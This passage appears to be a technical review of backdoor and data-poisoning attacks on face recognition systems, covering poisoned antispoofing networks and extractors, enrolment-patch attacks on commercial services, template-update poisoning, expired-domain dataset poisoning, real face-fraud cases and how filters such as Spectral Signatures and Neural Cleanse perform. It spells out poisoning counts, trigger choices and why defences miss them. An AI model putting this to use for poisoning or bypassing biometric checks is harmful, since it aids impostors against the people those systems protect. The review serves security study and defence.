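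The survival rate also understates the danger of a poisoned antispoofing network. It counts matches between different people, which is why the patch scores only 1.2%. But an impostor could hold up a photograph of the manager with the patch on it, and the extractor would correctly recognise the manager's face. In this pipeline, 99.3% of the patched spoofs passed the detector, and 43.3% of those passed the antispoofing check. The extractor recognised the same person in clean pictures about 97% of the time. If the patch doesn't disturb that match, the impostor would get in about 42% of the time.

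### What the antispoofing check stops

When only the extractor has a backdoor, nearly all of the patch's failures occur at the antispoofing check. The detector still finds about 99% of patched faces, but only about a fifth of them pass the check. The extractor then matches at least 94% of the pairs that reach it. The patch's survival rate was between 17.7% and 20.8% in all 20 pipelines.

The antispoofing network in these tests is clean, so it hasn't been trained to accept the trigger. It detects small flaws in texture and colour that reveal a print or a screen, and a sharp-edged square of random colours may resemble such a flaw. The wave passed much more often, at 79.4%, but Le Roux and colleagues don't explain why.

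However, their results also list a false rejection rate of 96.0% for the same unaltered network on live faces without a trigger. Taken literally, this means that only 4% of ordinary users pass the check, too few for any company to use it, and that adding the patch makes a live person about five times as likely to pass.

The figure is more likely a mislabelled acceptance rate. Tested on its own, the same network had an equal error rate of 2.8%, meaning that at a suitable threshold it wrongly rejected 2.8% of live faces and wrongly accepted 2.8% of spoofed ones. The poisoned antispoofing networks, which the researchers tested on spoofed faces, have values between 7.9% and 21.0% in the same column. Those values are plausible as the share of spoofed faces wrongly accepted as live, but as false rejection rates they would mean that poisoning had sharply reduced errors on live faces.

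If the column actually shows acceptance rates, 96% of ordinary live faces pass and the patch cuts this to 20.5%, so the antispoofing check is a real obstacle to this trigger. If the column's label is right, the survival rates come from a broken system and are a poor guide to a working one. Without the antispoofing stage, the survival rate would be about 97% for the patch and 90% for the wave, so a different antispoofing network could put the patch's rate anywhere between almost zero and 97%.

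Another result adds to the doubt. When Le Roux and colleagues inserted a network that rejects poor-quality face images before the antispoofing check, the patch's survival rate rose from 19.8% to 51.3%, because 59.4% of the remaining faces passed the antispoofing network. But the quality check removed only 9.7% of the faces, and even if the antispoofing network would have rejected all of them, its pass rate would have risen only from 20.5% to 22.7%. The two experiments must have differed in some other way, such as the pictures, the trigger's strength or the threshold, but the paper doesn't mention any such difference.

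Whether an attack works can also depend on the antispoofing network. The landmark shift attack with the wave had the highest survival rates in the study, between 81.7% and 93.9% in the ten pipelines with AENet. In the pipelines with the other network, MobileNetV2, its survival rate never exceeded 1.6%. AENet accepted nearly all the tilted, striped faces as live, while MobileNetV2 rejected nearly all of them. An attacker who didn't know which network the victim uses couldn't rely on this attack.

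### Poisoning the antispoofing network without a visible trigger

Le Roux and colleagues' poisoned spoofs carry a visible trigger and a wrong label. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to avoid both in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. Their trigger is one spoof image, such as a face shown on a screen. A separate network hides features of that image in photographs of live people, changing the photographs so little that a person hardly notices. They keep their correct label, "live", and the antispoofing network learns to treat the hidden features as a sign of a live face. The attack succeeds if the network later accepts the chosen spoof image as live.

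The attack needed a lot of poisoned training data. The injection rate appears to be the share of live training images that the attacker replaces, since the spoofed images stay unchanged. On SiW, a collection of videos of 165 people, the attack reached 100% success at injection rates of 50% and 60%, depending on the antispoofing method. On OULU-NPU, with 55 people, it reached only 43.3% at a rate of 80%. These figures come from the most successful combinations. In one of the other SiW tests, the attack didn't work on one of the two antispoofing methods without making it noticeably less accurate.

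In the 50% case, the average of the two error rates rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, although Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as almost nil. In the 60% case, the average fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. An attacker who can replace half of the live images more or less controls the data set, so the threat comes from a data supplier rather than an employee who adds a few photographs.

### Strangers who match without a poisoned extractor

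Some of the high survival rates have little to do with backdoors in the extractor. When Le Roux and colleagues poisoned only the antispoofing network, the clean extractor still matched many pairs of strangers who carried the same trigger. The table compares these match rates with those of poisoned extractors, for pipelines with the MobileNetV1 detector and the AENet antispoofing network.

| Extractor | Patch, clean extractor | Patch, poisoned extractor | Wave, clean extractor | Wave, poisoned extractor |
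|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9% | 97.8% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GhostFaceNet | 4.6% | 97.5% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| IRSE50 | 0.5% | 95.6% | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| ResNet50 | 1.3% | 97.2% | 64.7% | 95.6% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.5% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 95.7% |

With the patch, the poison clearly causes the matches. With the wave, the poison adds only six percentage points to the match rate on MobileFaceNet and almost nothing on RobFaceNet. Covering every face with the same stripes apparently makes the faces so similar that even a clean extractor confuses them. The comparison isn't exact, because the clean extractors processed spoofed faces and the poisoned ones processed live faces, but this difference is unlikely to explain a match rate of 89.6%.

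The pasted glasses had a similar effect, with clean extractors matching 23.8% to 80.0% of the pairs in these pipelines. Face generation attacks produce matches even more simply, because the detector passes on the trigger itself as the "face" and the extractor compares two copies of the same pattern.

The matching thresholds are also loose. A clean extractor hasn't been trained to respond to the patch, so its match rates in the table should be close to the ordinary false match rates, about 3% for MobileFaceNet and over 11% for RobFaceNet. At 3%, a stranger compared with 100 employees would probably match at least one of them without any trigger. A real door-access system would need a much stricter threshold, and Le Roux and colleagues don't report survival rates for one. The patch might still work, since the poison moves triggered faces very close together, but accidental matches from the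 wave and the glasses would probably become rarer.

### How few poisoned images the extractor needed

Most of these experiments used far more poisoned images than an insider could add. Le Roux and colleagues therefore lowered the poisoning rate for the all-to-one patch attack on MobileFaceNet until the attack failed. They trained on MS1MV2, which contains 5.8 million images of 85,000 people according to *ArcFace* (2018), or about 68 images per person. The poison counts, batch figures and target-class shares in the table follow from these numbers, assuming the target person has 68 clean images. The success rates are ranges across seven test sets.

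| Poisoning rate | Poison count | Poisoned images per batch of 1,024 | Target-class share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 51 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5.1 | 99.8% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 98.8% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.51 | 97.7% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.10 | 89.5% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack worked almost perfectly with 2,900 poisoned images but failed with 580, which is still ten times the number that Chen and colleagues needed for their sunglasses. The share of poisoned images and the amount of training on them don't explain the failure either. With 580 images, about 90% of the target's images were poisoned, compared with an estimated 11% in the sunglasses experiment. The extractor trained on poisoned images about 40,600 times over 70 passes through the data, roughly nine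 times the estimate for Chen and colleagues' network.

Le Roux and colleagues argue that the attack fails at the lowest poisoning rate because many batches contain no poisoned image, so the extractor forgets what it has learned about the trigger before the next poisoned image arrives. But if the batches are random, about 60% of them contain no poisoned image even at a rate of 0.0005, where the attack still works. At 0.0001, the share rises to about 90%. The explanation therefore requires that the extractor remember the trigger over an average gap of two or three batches but not over ten.

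That is possible, but Carlini and Terzis's models learned backdoors when only about 10% of the batches contained poison, and Turner and colleagues' networks did so at about 7%. The sweep also can't separate the effect of forgetting from that of having too few poisoned images, because the number of poisoned images and the gaps between them changed together. A better test would keep the 580 images and vary only how they are spread over the batches.

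The starting point of training may matter more than the gaps. Le Roux and colleagues trained their extractors on clean data for 120 passes, then fine-tuned them on the poisoned data, starting with a step size a tenth as large. The poison therefore had to change an already trained network in small steps, whereas Chen and colleagues' network learned faces and sunglasses together from the beginning. Le Roux and colleagues also used a small corner patch as the trigger instead of conspicuous glasses, and their task was harder because the extractor had to place triggered faces of new people close enough together to match. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

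The boundary could lie anywhere between 580 and 2,900 images, and the paper reports only one result per rate. The attack did slightly worse at a rate of 0.001 than at 0.0005, so chance differences between training runs probably affect the results.

*Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) found that 46.93% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, one of the seven test sets, also appear in the training set, MS1MV2. This overlap can't explain the attack's success at a poisoning rate of 0.0005. The 2,900 poisoned images could have shown at most 3.4% of the 85,000 people in the training set with the trigger patch, so almost no one in the tests had appeared in training wearing it.

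An insider at a company would find it hard to hide 2,900 images. The target person would have more than 40 times the average number of photographs, which a simple count per person would reveal. A supplier of training data could hide the images more easily.

### A sticky note on two days

Le Roux and colleagues also tested triggers in front of a webcam, with the detector triggers printed on white paper. The detector reliably detected the face generation trigger as a face, and when the accomplice and the impostor showed the same pattern, the survival rate was above 95%. In the landmark shift attack, the predicted landmarks flickered between the correct and the rotated positions, and the researchers didn't calculate a survival rate for it.

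To trigger the extractor's backdoor, the researchers chose an ordinary beige sticky note. They took 20 pictures of a note in someone's hand from different angles, cropped them and pasted them onto training faces, randomly varying the note's appearance. In digital tests, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. They then installed the extractor behind a clean detector and a clean antispoofing network and photographed ten people with a note in nine sessions over two days, which gave a little over 50 pairs of faces per day.

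The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The lower figure is more relevant to access control, because an accomplice would normally enrol days or months before the impostor arrives. An impostor who can try several times would do better than 20%, but attempts in the same light would tend to fail together. The estimates are also rough. With 50 pairs, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same ten people appear in many pairs. The paper doesn't report how often these people matched each other without the note, or how often the system recognised the same person on both days, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the trigger and how much from any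 general weakness of the system in new lighting.

The attack failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing it made the light on it uneven. The extractor had evidently learned to respond to a large beige area with clean edges. If the researchers used their standard poisoning rate of 5%, it learned this from about 290,000 poisoned images.

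## Evidence from commercial products and systems in use

Le Roux and colleagues could poison their pipelines because they trained every network themselves. Outsiders can't add images to a vendor's training set, so in the demonstrations below, researchers tamper with the faces that a commercial product stores when people enrol, without changing the vendor's network.

### One photograph at enrolment

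Many face recognition systems store a single embedding per person at enrolment, so one photograph of a disguised face can be enough to poison the whole reference. This count isn't comparable with the 57 or 2,900 images that researchers added to training sets, where clean images of the target counteract the poisoned ones.

In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested an attack called FIBA, which works like an all-to-one attack on a matcher but doesn't need a poisoned model. An insider enrols with a printed trigger over part of the face, and impostors later wear the same trigger. Le Roux and colleagues used a computed mask for the same type of attack in their pipeline tests.

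The first tests were digital and used six face recognition models. In the most successful series, strangers wearing a trigger computed on one model matched the insider at least 92% of the time on the other five. Without the trigger, strangers matched less than 1% of the time. With triggers computed from other photo collections, the success rate was as low as 52%.

When the insider's enrolment was not poisoned and only the impostor wore a computed patch, success rates on the same five models ranged from 0.2% to 85%. In that case the impostor's patch has to imitate a real face, whereas in FIBA both people only have to look like the patch.

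Chen, Shen and colleagues tested five commercial face comparison services. The digital test used 500 photographs. For the physical tests, five volunteers played insiders and five others wore the printed triggers in front of a camera, which gave 25 pairs of insider and wearer.

| Service | Digital test | Physical test, insider's edited photo uploaded | Physical test, insider photographed in the trigger |
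|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 60% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 24% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 16% | 8% |

The services differ so much that no single figure describes commercial face recognition. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that Huawei and Tencent use more robust models or check for such attacks, but they couldn't inspect the services to confirm this. On ArcSoft, the attack's success rate stayed above 95% under different lighting and above 85% when the camera was turned by up to 20 degrees.

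They also tested three access control devices, all with a liveness check. The impostors could adjust the trigger up to three times. One device accepted all 25 pairs and another accepted five. For the third, the paper reports 42% next to a count of 13 out of 25, which is 52%. When the impostors also wore ordinary face masks, all three devices accepted every pair.

In that last result, the devices were evidently recognising the trigger, rather than simply failing to tell people apart when almost no face was visible. Each device had five disguised insiders enrolled, and a test counted as a success only if the device picked the insider whose trigger the impostor was wearing. Guessing would have been right about one time in five.

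### Accomplices who wear nothing

*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which only the insider wears a printed patch, and only once, at enrolment. The stored embedding is then close enough to the faces of chosen accomplices that they can match it with bare faces, and the insider still matches it too. This avoids wearing a patch at the door every morning, which would attract attention. Unlike a trigger, this access can't be passed on to other people, because the insider has to know in advance who the accomplices are.

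Wu and colleagues tested the attack with 20 volunteers on two commercial face recognition systems. With one accomplice, it succeeded 87% of the time on Face++ and 86% on ArcSoft. With two accomplices, both of whom had to get in, it succeeded 41% of the time on Face++ and 47% on ArcSoft. With three or more, it succeeded at most 2% of the time.

Geometry probably explains part of this decline. One of the models that Wu and colleagues used in simulations had a similarity threshold of 0.24. At that threshold, by the earlier formula, k ≤ 1/s², one stored embedding could match at most 17 people with perpendicular embeddings. Even with full access to the model and carefully chosen accomplices, they got ten people past it only 11% to 36% of the time, depending on the photo collection. One stored embedding could match fewer people in a commercial system with a stricter threshold.

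The attack was also more sensitive to light than FIBA. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time between 200 and 400 lux, which covers typical indoor lighting, but only about 10% of the time at 600 lux. Switching among three camera brands made little difference.

Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) made digital face images that each matched several people at once, including people the researchers didn't know in advance. Their method makes changes across the whole image that are too small to notice, so it suits an uploaded photograph but not a live camera.

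Both enrolment attacks on commercial systems use a visible patch, so they depend on nobody looking at the enrolment photograph. Wu and colleagues assume that neither a person nor a program examines uploaded pictures. Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed 73 users of face recognition, who reported that staff rarely supervised them at enrolment or afterwards. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and it probably represents phone apps and student housing better than guarded buildings.

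### Systems that update the stored face

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems keep adding to the stored reference after enrolment. According to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019), Apple's Face ID adds a new sample after a successful match if the picture is good enough, or after a failed match if the user promptly enters the passcode. Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before any update.

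An attacker can exploit such updates without an insider. In the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues describe, someone with access to the sensor and one photograph of the victim presents a series of disguises, each close enough to the stored face for the system to accept it and add it to the reference. The reference gradually expands to cover the attacker's own face, and the attacker then needs no disguise. The victim can still get in, so has no reason to enrol again.

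The simulation used photographs of 400 people from VGGFace2, paired into 1,000 combinations of attacker and victim. Each victim started with ten stored photographs. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised photographs. The number of poisoned samples needed depended mainly on how the system compared a new face with the stored ones. The table gives the results for FaceNet.

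| Comparison rule | 1 poisoned sample | 3 poisoned samples | 10 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the average of all stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The same, with recent samples counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| The same, with recent samples counting more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

When a system averages its reference samples, the share that are poisoned matters. One poisoned sample among eleven moves the average only slightly, while ten among twenty move it halfway. When the system looks for the nearest sample instead, a single poisoned sample close to the attacker's face is enough, however many genuine ones there are. The training experiments leave it unclear whether the count or the share of poisoned samples matters, but here the answer follows from the comparison rule, which is known.

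The number of attempts is somewhat higher than the number of samples because the system rejected about a fifth of the disguises the attacker expected to pass. The attacker also needs to know the network. When the disguises were computed on a different network, the average success rate after ten samples was only about 15%, mostly because the system never accepted a first disguise.

Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking whether successive updates move the reference in the same direction, as an attacker's updates must. This check detected more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned sample. At the same setting, it wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 8% of genuine updates, and 11% to 15% when the owner had started wearing glasses. These results are for the averaging rule. Under the nearest-sample rule, 40% of attackers would already have gained access after one sample, before there was a second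 update to compare with the first.

All of this was a simulation with glasses drawn onto photographs. No one tested the attack on a phone, and the simulation had no liveness check or depth camera. The simulation shows a weakness in a type of updating, but it does not demonstrate a working attack on Face ID.

### Face collections with missing owners

Poisoning training data in the field requires access to it, and lapsed web domains provide some. Earlier figures gave the number of photographs that $1,000 would have bought in three face collections in 2022. Carlini and colleagues also measured the total exposure and how often people still download the collections. They bought several lapsed domains for each collection and logged requests to them for twelve months, counting a download only if one address fetched at least 90% of the images on those domains. The numbers of photographs in the table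 are calculated from their percentages.

| Collection | Photographs | On expired domains | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70%, about 96,000 | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51%, about 4,500 | at least 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48%, about 3,900 | at least 15 |

The oldest collection has lost the largest share of its domains, yet people downloaded it most often. The server logs can't show what the downloaders did with the pictures, such as whether they used them in a student's exercise or a supplier's product.

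Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can replace pictures but not their captions could poison a model trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. They chose captions whose pictures an attacker could have replaced for $1,000, swapped 1,000 of those pictures in their own copy of the collection, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time, although only 0.00025% of the data was poisoned. The attack targeted one particular picture, like the instance key of 2017, so it doesn't show that a wearable trigger would work at that poisoning rate.

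The remedy is a checksum for every image, which lets the downloader discard any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets of captioned images, none of them face datasets, began to publish checksums, and the most popular download tool got an option to verify them. VGG Face had no checksums. FaceScrub and PubFig have them, but most download tools ignore them. Three general web datasets released after the first version of the paper also lacked checksums.

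Checksums can reject harmless images, which may explain their slow uptake. One of the six collections originally had 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their checksums, since websites often resize or recompress images. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

### Triggers already in the pictures

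An attacker may not need to add any pictures, because public image collections already contain many photographs in which one everyday object appears next to various others. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two of these collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers, and found jeans, chairs, wheels, doormats and chain-link fences, among others.

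These objects became triggers only after the researchers relabelled the pictures that contained them. In a model trained on the correct labels, they led to the target label 0% of the time. After relabelling, the success rate was 68% on average for three objects from Open Images, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%.

The poisoning rate was 20%. With ten classes and at least 250 clean pictures in each, that means at least 625 relabelled pictures, far more than the dirty-label attacks with sunglasses needed. The number may be high partly because a chair or a pair of jeans varies so much from one photograph to the next, though the study wasn't designed to find the minimum number needed.

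*Natural Backdoor Datasets* matters here mainly because someone paid to label images could carry out the attack it describes without submitting any images. Every picture would be a genuine photograph from a known source, so checksums on the images wouldn't reveal the attack. Celebrity photographs often include sunglasses and hats, so the idea might carry over to faces, but Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used no face data. They also excluded triggers such as hands and eyes, because these would set off the backdoor by accident.

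### How impostors get past face checks in practice

In the incidents below where the method is known, criminals showed a false face to a system that had not been tampered with. None of the incidents involved a poisoned training set or a confirmed backdoor in a deployed face recognition system.

The largest loss comes from a tax fraud in China, which MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that keeps the ATLAS database of attacks on AI systems, puts at more than $77 million. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how two people used a camera hijack from 2018 to get into a local government's tax system, set up a shell company and send invoices to supposed clients. MITRE calls the fraud an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition, which suggests something like Sharif and colleagues' computed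 glasses rather than a camera hijack.

In a camera hijack, also called an injection attack, software on the phone sends the face check a prepared video in place of the live camera picture. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that ATLAS has since accepted a scenario of this type from iProov, a company that sells identity checks. The company's own test team produced the scenario, so it demonstrates a method rather than reporting a crime.

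Later cases mostly involve deepfakes, videos in which AI has put one person's face on another or animated a photograph. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1163* describes a man who used face-swap software to get into the payment accounts of 23 people. A court in Nanjing convicted him in October 2024. *Incident 806* in the same database describes a group in Hangzhou that also used face-swap software to pass the face checks of major platforms, and sold the personal data it found.

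The OECD's incident monitor lists several cases from 2026. Its entries are AI-generated summaries of news stories, so the details need some caution:

- In Japan, a group used manipulated or three-dimensional images to open bank accounts and take out loans, according to the OECD's *AI-Manipulated Images Used to Bypass Facial Recognition in Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026).
- In Vietnam, a group got into more than 1,000 bank accounts with face-spoofing software and manipulated phone cameras, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026).
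- In Changsha, China, a student bought forgery tools online and helped steal over 50,000 yuan with moving face videos, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026).

The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* (2026) notes that Indian authorities warned of the same method in June.

No official statistics appear to separate successful face fraud by whether it used photographs, masks or injected video. Individual cases can't fill that gap, because they include only what the police solved and the press reported, but they do suggest that video fraud is common enough to support a trade in tools. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026) describes a darknet seller of software that changes a face and voice in real time. Prices were already low by 2023,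 when Wang's *The Living Dead*, a talk on face recognition in mobile apps, reported black-market offers of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $300 for software with lessons and $250 for a prepared device.

These cases are more relevant to banks' remote identity checks than to face recognition at doors. In a remote check, the criminal usually holds the phone and can replace its video feed. A camera fixed to a wall belongs to the building's owner, so an impostor has to wear a physical disguise or tamper with the system beforehand. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which MITRE's own test team fooled a commercial face identification service with a physical disguise, without any poisoning.

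Known attacks on other kinds of AI do include poisoning. An early version of MITRE's case list, preserved in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, has two cases with "poisoning" in the title, one about Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the other about VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Three other cases on the list involve face recognition or a company that sells it: the tax fraud, MITRE's exercise and a misconfiguration at Clearview AI.

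### What the lack of reports is worth

Victims of bank fraud notice the missing money, which prompts an investigation. An attacker who uses a backdoor to get through a face recognition door leaves a log entry under the manager's name, and nobody will investigate it unless they notice that something is wrong. Even then, a false match is unremarkable. In Chen, Shen and colleagues' survey, 35 of the 73 users said that a face recognition system had at some point mistaken them for another person. An investigator could easily attribute the entry to an ordinary error and never examine the training data.

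How much the silence tells us depends on the chance *q* that a backdoor in use would become publicly known as one. If there were *N* such backdoors and their discoveries were independent, the probability of no reports at all would be

(1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

Nobody knows *q*, the chance that a given backdoor comes to light. If it were one in two, five backdoors would produce at least one report about 97% of the time, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that there are hardly any. If it were one in a hundred, there could be 100 backdoors in use and still a 37% chance of no reports. That chance would fall to 5% only if there were about 300. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against widespread use of backdoors by criminals, but it can't rule out a few, especially ones that their owners rarely use.

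The low price of the alternatives is another reason to expect few backdoor attacks on systems in use. Someone who wants to rob bank accounts can buy a working method for a few hundred dollars, without needing an accomplice on a data team or waiting for the next training run. This reasoning doesn't apply to an intelligence service or a dishonest supplier, who might want access to one building for years and could wait to get it.

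Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one suspicious case, which turned out to be a domain trader showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in their checks of LAION-400M. An active search like this is better evidence than a lack of reported attacks, but it covered only one way of poisoning data, and neither collection was made for face recognition.

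## Tests of defences

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data, during training, in the finished model, or in each picture that reaches the model in use. The choice depends partly on what the developer can access. A company that buys a finished extractor can't filter its training data, and a company that uses a supplier's online service can't examine the weights either.

### Filtering the training data

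Chen and colleagues tried two simple checks on their own poisoned data. The first was to count the images under each name, since dirty-label poisoning adds to the target's total. The totals ranged from about 100 to more than 6,000, so 57 extra images under one name didn't stand out. The second was the outlier filter that missed all the samples with faint glasses. It discarded the 5% of training images farthest from the rest. Discarding 5% at random would have removed about three of the 57 on average. Pose and lighting change the distance between two photographs far more than glasses blended in at a fifth of their strength.

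Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, two filters from 2018, compare a network's internal features instead of pixels. For both, the developers train a network on the suspect data, run every training image through it and record the outputs of a late layer. If the network recognises the manager's real photographs by the face and the poisoned ones by the glasses, the two groups should have different features, even though both are labelled as the manager.

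For each class, Spectral Signatures computes the average feature vector μ and the direction *v* in which the features vary most. An image with features φ gets the score

score = [(φ − μ)·v]²

In one method, the developers discard the images with the highest scores and retrain the model. Activation Clustering divides each class's features into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. Both methods work only if the poisoned images are a minority of their class and differ clearly from the clean ones.

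A small poison count makes this harder. If poisoned images make up a share ε of a class, and their features lie a distance Δ from the clean ones on average, they add

ε(1 − ε)·Δ²

to the variance of the class in that direction. Spectral Signatures finds the poison reliably only if this makes the direction the most variable one. Suppose the clean features hardly vary in the trigger's direction. With Chen and colleagues' estimated share of 11%, Δ must then be at least 3.2 times the clean features' standard deviation in their most variable direction. If the target has 6,060 clean images, 57 poisoned ones make up 0.9% of the class, and Δ must be more than 10 times that standard deviation. Activation Clustering has a similar problem. When poison is rare, the clearest division among one person's pictures may simply be between two video clips.

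Wenger and colleagues tested both filters on the models they had backdoored with real objects, using code from the filters' developers. They also tested Neural Cleanse, which inspects a finished model, and STRIP, which checks inputs. They left out the earrings and poisoned 25% of the training data. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected and the share of poisoned or triggered pictures that the other defences detected.

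| Object | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0% | 39% |

When Wenger and colleagues removed the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retrained the network from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. The number of poisoned photographs left after filtering helps explain this. By the earlier estimate, about 143 training photographs showed the trigger. A filter that finds 44% of them leaves about 80, more than the 57 used in Chen and colleagues' attack. If the filter removed no clean photographs, the poisoning rate would still be about 16%, within the range that Wenger and colleagues found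 sufficient.

Activation Clustering flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. Wenger and colleagues attribute its failure to the real objects used as triggers. They found that pictures with and without the objects activated largely the same neurons, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86, possibly because clean photographs already contain similar objects.

The test's design may also have contributed, because the poison made up an estimated 77% of the target's class, and a filter that treats the smaller group as poisoned would tend to discard the clean photographs. The results therefore don't show how well these filters would work if real glasses appeared in only a tenth of the manager's pictures.

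### Cleaning with a few verified images

Activation Clustering's success against digital triggers also depends on the attack. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared it with newer filters on CIFAR-10. They used four clean-label attacks: *Narcissus* and three versions of Nguyen and colleagues' attack, which selects atypical images. Each attack poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the target class. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining.

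| Attack | No filter | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Han and colleagues' filter | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Selected images, patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% | 7.0% |
| Selected images, blended picture | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% | 10.2% |
| Selected images, wave | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% | 7.2% |

SPECTRE refines Spectral Signatures by estimating how clean images normally vary and rescaling the features accordingly. FLARE, which combines features from all layers of the network, gave the lowest attack success rates on the selected images. But it lowered clean accuracy from about 95% to between 46% and 55%, so the cleaned model was of little use. With Han and colleagues' filter, clean accuracy stayed above 92%.

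Han and colleagues' method starts from images that an expert has already verified. In their standard set-up there are 22, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned. A separate network, trained on other pictures, turns every image into a feature vector *z*. The filter then estimates how likely training image *i* is to be poisoned:

g<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>·g<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>, with w<sub>ij</sub> = exp(τ·cos(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>))

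The sums run over the verified images, where *g*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate the estimate. The developers remove an image if its estimate is at least 0.5. The method fits nothing to the 22 images, so it cannot overfit them.

The method needs someone to have already found two poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had small changes and correct labels. Poisoned images with wrong labels are easier to recognise, but a reviewer first has to come across one. If 57 of 600,000 images were poisoned, a reviewer who picked images at random and recognised every poisoned one would need to check about 21,000 on average to find two.

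An attacker who knew about the filter could make the poisoned images differ more from one another, so that two examples would reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues discuss this but didn't test it, or what happens if someone wrongly verifies a poisoned image as clean. None of their experiments used faces or real objects.

### Changing how the network trains

Li and colleagues found that the loss falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and they based a training method on this difference. It sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the network to unlearn them. This relies on the network learning the poisoned images first. If there are only about ten poisoned images per pass, as estimated for Chen and colleagues' network, the loss on them might not fall early enough to identify them. In video data, a network may learn long runs of nearly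 identical clean frames just as quickly as poisoned images.

Le Roux and colleagues demonstrated a defence on face feature extractors, based on pruning identities early in training. This suits their all-to-one attack because almost all of the target identity's images were poisoned, even with the fewest poisoned images that worked. Deleting that identity would therefore remove very little clean data. In Chen and colleagues' attack, about 89% of the target's pictures were genuine by the earlier estimate. Deleting the target would remove the backdoor, but it would also remove the genuine pictures the system needs to recognise the manager.

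### Inspecting the finished model

Neural Cleanse searches a finished classifier for an unusually easy way to produce one particular label. For each label *t*, it computes a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which determines where and how strongly the pattern covers an image. The search minimises

average loss of f((1 − m)·x + m·p) on label t + λ·(size of m)

over clean images *x* of other classes, where λ sets how much a larger mask counts against the result. In a clean network, turning everybody into the manager should require a large change. In a backdoored one, a patch the size of the trigger may be enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes for all labels and gives the model an anomaly score. A score above 2 indicates a backdoor. The developers need the weights and some clean images, but not the training data.

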